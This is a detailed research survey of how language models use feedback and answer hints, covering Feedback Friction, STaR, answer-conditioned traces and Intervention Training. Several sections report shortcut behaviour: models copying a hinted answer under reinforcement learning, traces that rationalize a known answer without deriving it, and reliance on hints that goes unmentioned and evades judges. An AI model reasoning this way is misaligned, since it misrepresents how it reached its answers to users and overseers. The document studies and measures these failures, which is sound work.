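Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, set out to give models feedback that was as good as possible. One model, the solver, answers a problem. If the answer is wrong, a feedback model reads the problem, the solver's attempts so far, the correct answer and, where the dataset has one, a worked solution. It then explains which steps were wrong or how to reach the answer. The solver tries again with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them in the prompt, for up to ten rounds. A filter removes the correct answer from the feedback but leaves the intermediate steps. (In five-digit multiplication it also removes the partial products, because the solver would otherwise only have to add them up.)

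They compared three kinds of feedback:

- a bare statement that the answer is wrong
- feedback that the solver writes for itself after seeing the correct answer and any worked solution
- feedback that GPT-4.1 mini writes from the same information

The solvers were three Llama models (Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4-Scout and Llama-4-Maverick) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks included competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), trivia, general-knowledge exams and multiplication. Only wrong answers got another attempt, as in the results that Huang and colleagues questioned, so accuracy couldn't fall.

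The content of the feedback made a large difference. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Llama-4-Maverick solved 22 with GPT-4.1 mini's feedback and 14 when told only that its answers were wrong. Llama-4-Scout solved ten more problems with GPT-4.1 mini's feedback than without it, and Llama-3.3 solved eight more. Feedback from the solver itself gave results between the two. Some of the extra successes may have required little new reasoning, since the filter catches only the final answer and ten rounds of feedback can reveal most of a solution.

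Even so, every solver leveled off below its target accuracy, the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. The best models finished 15% to 25% below the target on AIME and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA. No model got above 20% on multiplying five-digit numbers in base 16.

GPQA questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected letter would be right by its fourth attempt. Llama-4-Maverick reached only 85.9% accuracy after ten rounds of feedback that its answer was wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that models often kept returning to the same one or two letters.

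Part of the reason is that most of the solvers ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. Raising the temperature each round helped little. Sampling 25 answers and discarding any that the solver had already tried worked better, but accuracy still fell short of the target on every dataset. A question with four options has only three wrong letters, so if it was still unsolved after ten rounds, all 25 samples must have repeated rejected letters in most of those rounds, leaving aside any unreadable answers.

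*Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that on the GSM8K word problems, retries within one conversation solve fewer problems than the same number of independent attempts, because the answers vary less. Retrying after a bare "wrong" is therefore a weak baseline, and the comparison on AIME may overstate how much the feedback improves on independent attempts.

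### Why the errors persisted

Jiang and colleagues used o4-mini to classify the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved. Depending on the task, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of these failures to Claude not following good feedback, and human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. Faulty feedback accounted for 25% to 31% of failures on TriviaQA and MMLU Pro, where the feedback model had only the final answer, and at most 14% on AIME and GPQA, where it had a worked solution. Few problems remained unsolved on AIME and GPQA, however. So a supervisor who knows only the answer is more likely to give bad hints.

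The label "not following feedback" also covers cases where the feedback offered little to follow. In one example, Llama-4-Scout answered that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also called the Green Revolution, which didn't match the answer key. The feedback was to review the historical timeline and find the crop that came first, and the model answered wheat again. Histories of the Green Revolution usually begin with Norman Borlaug's wheat in Mexico, so the model's answer was defensible, and the feedback contained no fact against it.

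Of the explanations Jiang and colleagues tested, their results supported only the model's confidence. To measure it, they sampled 50 answers to a retry prompt, grouped them by final answer and computed the entropy −Σ P log P, where P is the probability of each group. The entropy is zero when all the answers agree. At the lowest entropies, models corrected almost none of their wrong answers after feedback, and at higher ones they corrected 40% to 80%. This link is partly circular because the samples were taken with the feedback already in the prompt, so if nearly all 50 repeat the rejected answer, the next retry probably will too. A simpler measure, the average probability of the tokens in the first answer, didn't predict improvement consistently.

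There was no consistent link between how much of the feedback models used and either the subject's familiarity, measured by Wikipedia page views, or the number of steps in the problem. Llama-4-Scout, for example, improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit. Different models also failed on different questions: of 29 GPQA questions that at least one of three Llama models got wrong, only two were missed by all three. Asking the models whether they understood the feedback didn't help explain the failures either, because they answered yes more than 95% of the time.

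### Later models

The closest follow-up, *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models, which newer models have since overtaken. They attempted hard mathematics, programming and puzzles, with feedback from a teacher model that could see the solution or the test results. GPT-5 did consistently better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even on a mathematics set where their first-attempt scores were almost equal. All the models still left many problems unsolved after several rounds.

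One of their examples shows how hard it is to tell whether a model ignored a hint or received a poor one. When asked for the leading behavior of a solution to a differential equation, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered −1/(x − t) and gave the same answer after two rounds of feedback. The expected answer was 1 + 1/√(x − t), but the second hint suggested adding a smaller correction to the existing solution, which would have left the leading term unchanged.

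Klissarov and colleagues then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics conversations with a teacher, rewarding it for reaching the right answer in any round. This training raised its accuracy on a set of language puzzles, solved with a teacher's help, from 42% to 56%. With ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts, its accuracy was 42.35%, so using feedback seems to be partly a separate skill from solving problems.

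Results look much better on open-ended tasks. *RefineBench* (2025) grades answers to 1,000 problems against checklists. Without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by only 1.8 points over repeated revisions. With targeted feedback, commercial models and large open-weight ones came close to perfect scores within five rounds. Adding a missing point to an answer is probably easier than finding a new route through a proof.

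In tests on logic puzzles, *In-Place Feedback* (2025) found that models used less of the new feedback as a conversation grew longer. Correcting the faulty passage in the model's answer and letting the model continue from there worked better than adding a comment afterwards.

### Hints that small models write for themselves

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, logic and yes/no questions about sports. After a model answered incorrectly, it saw its reasoning and the correct answer, then wrote a hint of one to three sentences that was not supposed to reveal the answer. It then tried the question again with only the hint added.

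Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points on average. This is a share of all questions, so a model that started at 80% accuracy would have to correct 22% of its failures to gain that much, but one that started at 40% would have to correct only 7%.

Telling the model that it was wrong, without a hint, gained 2.45 points. Averaging the published results by task gives a gain of about 4.8 points on the sports questions, where rejecting one answer leaves only the other, and 0.9 on word problems with free-form answers. The comparison with hinted retries isn't quite even, because the prompt without a hint asked for only a final answer, while the hinted one asked for reasoning. The study also didn't give the models a second attempt from the original prompt, so some of the 4.4-point gain may come from sampling again.

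Many of the hints were too general, illogical or empty. The two models specialized in mathematics often invented continuations of the problem or repeated themselves. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and many of them contained repeated reasoning, unrelated statements or phrases such as "let me think". The instructions may have contributed to the poor hints, since they required hints to read like neutral background information. The models also had no worked solution, so to write a useful hint they had to work out how to reach an answer they had just missed.

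### Stating the missing fact and advising a check

Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) compared the two directly in *Guessing Without Momentum*, using ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. They looked at serious mistakes by a Qwen3.8-Flash-Next model. In most of the cases they chose, the model had found a useful rule and then misread evidence already in its own program's output. They returned to the point of each mistake and sampled 16 replies with nothing added, 16 with five sentences advising the model to check, and 16 with a computed note of the missed fact. The table shows how many replies took the same next step as a successful play.

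| Game and mistake | Nothing added (each batch) | Advice to check | Computed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR25, control changes object | 14 | 12 | 16 |
| R11L, click places the piece | 8, 7 | 3 | 15 |
| FT09 level 2, one cell miscopied | 1, 1 | 0 | 8 |
| FT09 level 1, pattern misread as matching | 4, 1, 2 | 1 | 11 |
| TU93, a move from the successful play | 0, 3 | 2 | 4 |

In total, 54 of 80 replies matched a successful play with the note, compared with 18 of 80 with the advice and an average of about 26 of 80 with nothing added. The advice was therefore no better than adding nothing. The measure misses other good moves because it counts only agreement with one successful play.

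The advice probably failed because following it required the same ability that had just failed. A model that misread a pattern can misread it again, and the advice doesn't identify which of the model's many readings is wrong. With the note, the model doesn't have to find the error itself.

Models don't always use true feedback, however. In a separate test, the model used two computed descriptions of the action that ended a level in 0 of 32 replies. When a person wrote a correction that addressed the model's mistaken claim, the model used it in 10 of 16 replies.

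A hint that locates an error without saying what is wrong falls between a fact and general advice. Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2025), in *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*, asked older models to repair corrupted data. For the Titanic passenger list, the weak hint named the affected columns, and the strong one added, for example, that the recorded sex of female survivors was wrong. Hints generally helped, but a weak one sometimes led a model to make a harmful change to a column it would otherwise have left alone. A supervisor who tells a model that a reasoning step is wrong, but can't say why, risks the same result.

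A better next step also doesn't guarantee a better outcome. Aioanei and colleagues tested a package of notes, experimental actions, error reports and optional resets by comparing 975 whole games with it to 975 without it. The mean score was 19.19 with the package and 18.84 without, a difference of 0.35 with a standard error of 0.67. A game involves many decisions, and the package may have had drawbacks that offset the benefit of the notes.

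They also restarted four failed games from a point before the end, and the model completed the level in 19 of 40 attempts with no help. If they had tried a useless hint once at each point, it would have appeared to work about half the time.

Their experiment trained general advice into the model's parameters. They asked the model to rewrite its replies to include checks, then trained it on 736 of the rewrites with the request removed. The share of stated rules that it checked against the game record rose from 18% to 82%, but the number of levels it completed in 30 new games fell from 141 to 55 under the same time limit. Its replies were also more than three times as long, so the drop may be due to their length rather than to the checks themselves.

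### How retry success limits the training data

Suppose a model fails a share f of N problems, and each hinted retry succeeds with probability q. With up to k independent retries per problem, the trainer can expect N · f · [1 − (1 − q)^k] corrected traces. For 1,000 problems with f = 0.4 and q = 0.15, that is 60 traces after one retry and 111 after two. In practice, retries tend to repeat earlier answers, so later ones usually add fewer traces than the formula gives.

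The success rate also determines which problems those traces come from. Suppose 200 of the 400 failures are near misses that a hint fixes half the time, and the other 200 are hard problems that a hint fixes 2% of the time. One retry per problem yields about 100 traces from the near misses and 4 from the hard problems. Eight retries per problem yield about 199 and 30, so the hard problems still supply 13% of the traces.

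Near misses are also the problems a model may solve by itself with a few more attempts. Hints can help most on problems where every attempt fails, including those where the model gives the same wrong answer every time. But in *Feedback Friction*, feedback fixed these confident errors least often.

Under favorable conditions, most retries with feedback can be valid. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol located an error in a failed trace from Qwen3-4B and wrote a repair instruction. Qwen3-4B then continued from the error with both the instruction and the full solution in view. Of 499 continuations, 383 were valid and self-contained, 36 depended on the solution and 80 were invalid. But the experiment used only questions that Qwen3-4B had already solved at least once without help.

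## The final answer as the hint: STaR and its successors

A supervisor who has only an answer key can still give a hint, namely the answer itself. This tells the model where its reasoning should end and nothing about how to get there. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced the best-known way to train on such hints. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) needs a large set of questions with answers and a handful of worked examples, and it repeats these steps:

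1. The model writes a reasoning trace and an answer for each question, with the worked examples in its prompt. The trainer keeps the traces that end in the right answer.
2. For each question the model got wrong, the trainer marks the right answer in the prompt and the model writes a new trace, a step called rationalization. The trainer keeps the new trace if it ends in the marked answer.
3. The trainer removes the mark, so that every trace follows the unhinted prompt, and fine-tunes the original model on all the traces it kept.
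4. The fine-tuned model writes the traces for the next round, until accuracy stops rising.

In one worked example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. According to the trace, the answer should be a place for grocery items before checkout, and a grocery cart makes the most sense.

### What the hint added in 2022

Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions with five options.

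| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Answers only, no reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

About nine tenths of STaR's improvement on CommonsenseQA came from checking the model's unhinted attempts and training on the correct ones. On GSM8K, the run with hints scored 0.6 percentage points higher, or about 8 of the 1,319 test problems, but it also had ten more rounds. Hinted traces covered only 0.5% of the GSM8K training problems, so they are unlikely to have contributed much.

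Hints helped more with adding long numbers. After one round with hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%, and the model learned to add numbers of several lengths at once. Without hints, it had to master each length before making progress on the next. A mistake in the written working nearly always produces a wrong sum, so checking the answer catches nearly all faulty reasoning. On a multiple-choice question with five options, by contrast, a random guess passes the check a fifth of the time.

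Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling more traces, with more randomness, instead of using hints. This gave worse models than STaR without hints, because it produced more traces that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. By contrast, *Beyond Human Data* (2023), which trained Google's stronger PaLM 2 models, reports that hints substantially increased the number of such traces in preliminary experiments, and its method relies on repeated sampling instead. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) found that even with hints, STaR often had no good trace for the hardest questions, ignored them, and memorized a fixed set of traces for the rest.

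Some of STaR's traces give no reason for their answers. When asked where one can gain knowledge other than from school or text, the model restated the question and gave "meeting" as the answer. In some runs, Zelikman and colleagues left hinted prompts in the training data, and the model learned that the marked answer was always right. When asked where a man might be waiting for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, but concluded that the answer was the train station.

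### The same problems, with and without sight of the answer

In principle, hinted traces could be just as good as unhinted ones. If a model followed Bayes' rule, the probability of a trace r given the problem x and the answer y would be

p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) / p(y | x)

This is the distribution a trainer gets by sampling without the hint and keeping the traces that reach y, so the hint would only reduce the number of samples needed. But a language model shown an answer continues the prompt containing it instead of carrying out this calculation, and people often write justifications after a known answer.

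Lee, Lee and colleagues (July 2026), who are unconnected with SPEAR's team, tested the difference in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B write traces under two prompts. The blind prompt contained only the problem, while the other also gave the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only traces with correct answers, from the 935 mathematics problems for which both prompts had produced one. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on each prompt's traces. The scores are averages over three training runs.

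| Test | Trained on blind traces | Trained on answer-shown traces |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade school | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Minerva, graduate science | 48.7% | 38.5% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025, olympiad level | 71.7% | 44.4% |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before training, so training on the blind traces produced no measurable gain, and training on the answer-shown traces made the model worse. The answer-shown traces were shorter, but length didn't cause the drop. When Lee, Lee and colleagues cut each blind trace to the length of the matching answer-shown trace, the model trained on the shortened traces still scored 95.0%.

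The instruction did more harm than seeing the answer. When the prompt still contained the answer but the instruction was to derive it from scratch and state it only at the end, the resulting traces gave a score of 90.7%. Two more neutral instructions gave 93.7% and 94.3%.

### The answer-first rate

To measure how often a trace works backward from the answer, Lee, Lee and colleagues define the answer-first rate, the share of traces in which the correct answer appears within the first 20% of the reasoning. On the same problems, the rate was 26.6% for the blind traces and 47.4% for the answer-shown traces.

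The blind rate is well above zero partly because some answers, such as 2, turn up early in almost any algebra. A stricter cutoff separates the two sets better. The answer appears within the first 5% of the trace in 13.3% of blind traces and 41.9% of answer-shown ones.

They then divided the answer-shown traces into 438 where the answer appears early and 497 where it doesn't, and trained a model on each group. Over three runs, models trained on the early group averaged 67.3% on MATH-500, and those trained on the late group averaged 85.1%. Training on blind traces for the same two groups of problems gave 94.0% and 94.8%, so the problems don't explain the gap. In one run, deleting only the line where the answer first appears in each early trace, about 1.4% of the text, raised the score from 64.2% to 88.8%.

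The answer-shown training traces were about 5,800 characters shorter on average than the blind ones, but the model trained on them wrote more on MATH-500, averaging 17,882 characters compared with 13,884 for the model trained on blind traces. Lee, Lee and colleagues explain that a writer who knows the answer can skip the search for it. A model trained on such traces gets no practice in finding an unknown answer or recognizing when it has found one, so at test time it keeps writing without settling on an answer.

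Its failures fit this explanation. It gave no readable answer to 7.4% of the problems, versus 0.4% for the other model, and was 9.5 points less accurate on the problems that both answered. It had also learned to name an answer early, which it did in 74.2% of its wrong solutions and 44.7% of its right ones. The early answer was always correct in the training traces, but at test time it is a guess, and the traces contain no examples of what to do when the working contradicts it.

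The damage ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points across the eight models tested this way. It correlated strongly (0.96) with how much seeing the answer raised each model's answer-first rate, and a trainer can measure that increase before fine-tuning. A ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, had the largest increase, but both of its trained versions broke down, so its results can't be used to test the pattern.

### Problems the model can't solve blind

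Lee, Lee and colleagues recommend generating traces without showing the model the answer. That works for their 935 problems because the model could solve all of them unaided. STaR shows the answer only on problems the model has failed, and for those there may be no usable trace generated without it.

They came closer to this case by adding hinted traces for failed problems to a set of correct blind traces. Qwen3-8B then scored 91.2% on MATH-500, against 95.2% with the blind traces alone. A weaker model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, scored 90.7% against 92.2%. The drop was smaller than in the main experiment, but the hinted traces still lowered both models' scores. However, Qwen3-8B had almost no room to improve on this test, so its score couldn't have risen much even if it had learned to solve harder problems.

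Hinted traces did help on a different kind of task. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several supplied passages. They also tested it on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar dataset they hadn't trained it on.

| Training targets | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.2% | 51.6% |
| The model's own correct traces | 42.6% | 52.1% |
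| The same, plus hinted traces for failures | 51.0% | 61.3% |
| Answers only | 56.2% | 47.9% |

Adding hinted traces raised accuracy by about 9 points on both datasets. It also expanded the training set from 1,466 questions to 3,671, so part of the gain may come from training on more questions and answers. Another run supports this. It used one of the model's own drafts for every question. When a draft had failed, the run kept its wrong reasoning but put the right answer at the end. This run scored 55.2% on MuSiQue, better than the hinted traces, and 57.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, somewhat worse. The comparison isn't exact, because this run also chose the best of four drafts and repeated some questions more often.

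The supplied passages probably make these hints safer. A model given the answer can look for the sentences that support it, and those sentences will also be available at test time. A mathematics problem contains no such text, so the model has to invent the missing steps.

### Discard, explain or correct

A trainer who knows the answer has several ways to deal with a wrong trace. Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, compared them in October 2026. They illustrate the choices with a rectangle whose sides are 3 and 2. The question is whether its perimeter is 6 or 10, and the wrong trace multiplies the sides and answers 6. The trainer can:

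- discard the trace and leave the question out
- show the right option to the model that wrote the trace, and replace the trace with a fresh explanation: each length counts twice, which gives 6 + 4 = 10
- keep the trace and append a correction: the product gives the area, and the four sides add up to 10

The traces came from DeepSeek V4 models and the questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options. The learners were three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each. Corrected traces worked best, and Goncharov and colleagues adopted them for their main method. Explaining every answer, including those the DeepSeek models had answered correctly, made the learners worse.

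Correcting the traces helped only slightly. The three learners averaged 52.49% with corrected traces and 51.61% with uncorrected ones. When they could write only half as much reasoning, they averaged 52.65% with corrected traces and 52.78% with uncorrected ones. Each figure comes from a single run per learner. Adding a few answers without reasoning to the corrected traces helped more, raising the average to 55.08% even when the questions for those answers were picked at random.

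A corrected trace is useful because most of it was written before the answer was given and because it shows how to recover from a mistake. But ordinary fine-tuning on the whole text also makes the mistake more probable, since the learner is trained to multiply the sides first and then correct itself by adding them. The experiment may understate the value of corrections. Training used only the first 8,192 characters of each trace, which cut off any corrections at the end of the fifth of traces that were longer. The mistakes were also made by the DeepSeek models, so the learners may not have been prone to them.

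Li and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-14B, edit the learner's own drafts, showing it the right answer only when a draft was wrong. Training on the edited drafts gave 58.4% on MuSiQue and 68.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 55.4% and 48.3% when the larger model wrote fresh reasoning without seeing the drafts. That comparison includes drafts that were already right. Leaving only the failed drafts unrepaired gave 57.7% and 62.6%, so repairing failures made no clear difference on MuSiQue, the training task, but added 6 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

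### Does success vanish when the hint is removed?

Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because a model that copies the answer from its prompt gets the full reward. In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of hint on problems where every rollout had failed: a general cue about the knowledge needed, the first quarter of a solution, an explanation of the answer, and the answer itself. Accuracy after training was highest with the general cue and fell in the order listed. They found that a model given the answer often learned simply to output it, even though the prompt said not to accept it blindly.

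In their method, seven of eight rollouts see the hint. If those seven copy the answer and the eighth tries to solve the problem and fails, GRPO gives each copy an advantage of +0.38 and the failed attempt −2.65. Training then makes copying more likely and most strongly discourages the only attempt made without a hint, which is how the model will be used.

In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose counting a trace as shortcut reasoning if its answer is right with the hint in the prompt but the model gets the problem wrong without it. In one experiment, they numbered each training question with its own answer. The model earned more reward during training than a normally trained one, but its performance collapsed when the numbers were missing or misleading.

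The test is clearest when applied to a trained model, as in that experiment. It is harder to interpret for a single trace. Suppose a model succeeds half the time whether or not it sees the hint. One hinted and one unhinted attempt will then look like shortcut reasoning a quarter of the time by chance. More importantly, any hint that makes an unsolvable problem solvable will fail the test, even if the resulting trace is a valid derivation. In the remainder problem, a model told that the answer is 3 might recheck its division and correctly find 192 = 27 · 7 + 3. It needed the hint, but the trace is sound. (Hint reliance has the same limitation, although it measures dependence by degree.)

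### What a correct answer proves, and what filters can repair

A right answer is good evidence of sound reasoning only if unsound reasoning rarely leads to it. Suppose half of all traces are sound and always end correctly, and that without a hint 5% of the unsound traces also end correctly. Then 95% of the traces that pass the answer check are sound. If the model has seen the answer and 90% of its unsound traces end with it, the check removes almost nothing, and only 53% of the traces that pass are sound.

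Even traces generated without a hint can reach the correct answer through bad reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes cases where a model finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for |x|, or assumes that a triangle is equilateral and happens to be right. It also describes "miracle steps", in which the correct value suddenly appears after confused working that doesn't lead to it. A hint makes miracle steps easy because it supplies the correct value.

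Filtering out traces that state the answer early helps somewhat. In the experiment by Lee, Lee and colleagues, it recovered about two fifths of the lost accuracy. The remaining traces were still about 10 points worse than blind ones, because the answer can steer a trace without being stated.

A model can also judge the text. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) describes hinted traces with statements like "the answer is provided, and thus the correct answer is malicious". To address this, the paper used a more detailed prompt and a judge that kept only traces that read like independent analysis. This removes open references to the hint, but it also favors traces in which the model uses the hint without mentioning it.

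Zhang and colleagues found that shortcut reasoning can be hard to detect by reading a trace. They had GPT-4o look for it in the mathematics traces of a model trained on the numbered questions. GPT-4o's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.62 out of 1. They scored 0.90 by interrupting the model after each step, forcing it to answer, and measuring how concentrated its next-token probabilities were. If the probabilities are already highly concentrated after the first few steps, the model probably didn't get its answer from the later ones. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it can wrongly flag an easy problem that the model solved at once.

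A filter can only select from the traces the model wrote. If every hinted trace for a problem justifies the given answer without deriving it, a perfect filter rejects them all, and the problem drops out of training just as it would have without the hint.

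## Correcting only the first wrong step: Intervention Training

In STaR, the model sees the answer while writing a whole new trace, so the answer can influence every line. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) limits that influence to one step. Its method, Intervention Training (InT), keeps a failed trace up to its first error and has the model use a reference solution to rewrite only that step.

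### Which step deserves the blame

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5, and the model writes:

1. Fifty are divisible by 2.
2. Twenty are divisible by 5.
3. Ten are divisible by both.
4. So 50 + 20 + 10 = 80 are divisible by 2 or 5.
5. That leaves 100 − 80 = 20.

The first three steps are right. The fourth should subtract the ten numbers that were counted twice, which would give a total of 60 and a final answer of 40. The fifth step subtracts correctly but uses the wrong total from the fourth.

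GRPO ignores these differences. If two of the eight rollouts in the group are right, every token of this trace gets an advantage of about −0.58, so the update makes the three correct steps less likely along with the wrong one. Successful rollouts that contain the same steps counteract this, but hard problems have few successful rollouts. Working out how much each step contributed to the outcome is called the credit-assignment problem.

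Longer traces make this problem worse. The failed traces that Yang and colleagues studied often ran to hundreds of steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro placed more than 60% of the first errors after the 50th step. A trainer could estimate the value of each step by sampling many continuations from it, or train a second model to predict that value. Both methods take a lot of compute, and neither provides a better step to replace the bad one.

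### How InT builds a training example

1. The model attempts the problem without a hint and fails.
2. The model sees the problem, the reference solution and its own attempt, divided into numbered steps. It checks each step and picks out the first critical error, meaning a factual or logical mistake that the trace doesn't later correct.
3. It writes a replacement for that step without giving the final answer. The trainer discards replacements that contain the answer.
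4. With the reference solution removed, the model continues 32 times from the steps before the error plus the replacement. The trainer keeps the correction if at least one continuation reaches the right answer.
5. The trainer fine-tunes the model on the corrections it kept, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning without hints.

In the example, the replacement might be "Adding 50 and 20 counts the multiples of 10 twice, so I need to subtract them once." The fine-tuning target is then the first three steps followed by this sentence. It includes neither the old fourth and fifth steps nor a new ending. If x is the problem, y_t is step t, t* is the number of the wrong step and ỹ is the replacement, the loss is

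L = −Σ_{t<t*} log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π(ỹ | x, y_<t*)

This loss penalizes the wrong step only indirectly. Making the replacement more probable after the same three steps leaves less probability for the alternatives, including the wrong step.

Like SPEAR, InT uses the unhinted prompt in the loss, but only the replacement depends on the reference solution, which lowers the risk of training the model to make claims it hasn't derived. Replacements are typically under 200 tokens, while full rollouts average nearly 7,000.

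### How often a corrected trace succeeds

Yang and colleagues tested the corrections on 334 olympiad-level problems that their model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, had failed 128 times each.

| What the model continues from | Successful attempts | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.098% | 40 |
| The steps before the error | 0.073% | 31 |
| The same steps and the original wrong step | 0.071% | 29 |
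| The steps before the error and a replacement written without the reference | 0.17% | 47 |
| The steps before the error and a replacement written with the reference | 1.56% | 80 |

Replacing the first wrong step made success 22 times as likely as continuing from the original error, though more than 98% of attempts still failed. Most of the improvement came from the reference solution. Without it, the model's corrections worked about a ninth as often.

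(The first four success rates are too low for the stated 32 attempts per problem, since 40 successes in 334 × 32 attempts would already be 0.37%. They would fit 128 attempts. If only those four rows had the extra attempts, the last column understates the benefit of the reference.)

Restarting just before the error worked no better than keeping it, so the benefit came from the content of the replacement. In an earlier experiment, which Yang and colleagues describe in an appendix, restarting did help. Gemini 2.5 Pro located the errors of a smaller model, e3-1.7B, on 235 problems. The smaller model's success rate was 0.97% from scratch, 2.37% when it restarted before the error, and 3.72% with Gemini's replacement. Restarting in the right place therefore provided about half of the gain. It may have helped here because Gemini located the errors more accurately, or because the problems were close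 enough to the model's ability that a second chance was sufficient.

A replacement "step" can also reveal more than one step of the solution, since the prompt tells the model to sketch the next steps without leaving out any key insight. In one sample output, the problem is to find the smallest possible number of distinct blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms in an integer sequence that never becomes periodic. The answer is 2,026. The model's replacement mentions a sequence with exactly k + 1 distinct blocks of length k, which gives the answer when k is 2,025. It passed the model's own check for leaks because 2,026 doesn't appear in it. A continuation could then get full marks without showing that no other such sequence has fewer blocks. The replacement also includes a teacher's question, "Can you think of a way to construct such a sequence?", although the prompt specifies the student's perspective.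 Training on text like this would teach the model to include such questions in its own reasoning.

Yang and colleagues also compared replacements with hints taken from the first third of the reference solution. Replacements led to at least one success on 18 of 176 problems, the hints on 11, and both together on 25. However, they had chosen these problems because 16 attempts with such hints had all failed, so the comparison was biased against the hints. The combined result still suggests that a good start and a later correction help with different problems.

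### What the fine-tuning leaves out

To choose the fine-tuning target, Yang and colleagues trained several versions of the model and tested them on 235 problems. The version described above solved 202 of them at least once and succeeded in 7.7% of attempts. A version trained without the filter that requires a successful continuation solved 196 and succeeded in 5.1% of attempts. A version trained on the replacement but not the preceding steps solved 162. They had expected this drop, because a model that starts its solution differently will make different mistakes, and the replacement is irrelevant to those.

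Adding the successful continuation to the target lowered performance the most, with the model solving only 111 problems and succeeding in 2.3% of attempts. Yang and colleagues explain that imitating a complete solution narrows what the model explores in later reinforcement learning. That can't be the whole reason, since they measured the drop before any reinforcement learning, and narrower exploration wouldn't obviously lower the average success rate. Another possibility is that many of the continuations reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, which the answer check can't detect.

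### Benchmark results

Of 4,048 hard problems, 1,076 had a correction that led to at least one success. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on these corrections, then trained it with 400 steps of GRPO. The table shows accuracy on four sets of competition problems. The scores for AMO-Bench and Apex Shortlist are pass@8, and the averages are recalculated from the four published scores.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT Nov. 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Average |
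|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 41.6% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 25.1% |
| RL alone | 23.5% | 46.5% | 35.2% | 22.7% | 32.0% |
| RL with solution openings as hints | 16.9% | 47.3% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 29.9% |
| Reference solutions, then RL | 11.6% | 27.5% | 25.2% | 20.5% | 21.2% |
| Whole traces rewritten by the model, then RL | 15.5% | 38.7% | 36.7% | 23.9% | 28.7% |
| InT, then RL | 25.6% | 49.8% | 36.2% | 28.2% | 34.9% |

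The headline gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench is measured against the untrained model. Reinforcement learning alone provided 11.8 of those points, and InT added 2.2. The test used 40 problems, so a single problem is worth 2.5 points, more than InT added. The benchmark's other 360 problems were in the pool from which Yang and colleagues drew their training set, so the test also favored models trained on that pool. Even without InT, the model trained with reinforcement learning slightly outscored the larger gpt-oss-20b, which scored 23.4%.

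Across the four benchmarks, InT scored an average of 3.0 points higher than reinforcement learning alone. The published lead is 5.5 points because that average also includes the reward on the training problems, where InT reached 28.8% and reinforcement learning alone reached 13.5%. The 3-point lead is still encouraging, since InT was ahead on all four benchmarks. But nobody trained a model on corrections written without the reference solution, so it isn't clear how much of the lead depends on that hint.

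Fine-tuning on full reference solutions left the model worse than before any training, even after reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model finding those solutions improbable. Learning to produce them makes its output more random, which is a poor start for reinforcement learning. InT's training texts were the most probable of those they compared, as expected, since the model had written most of each one without help.

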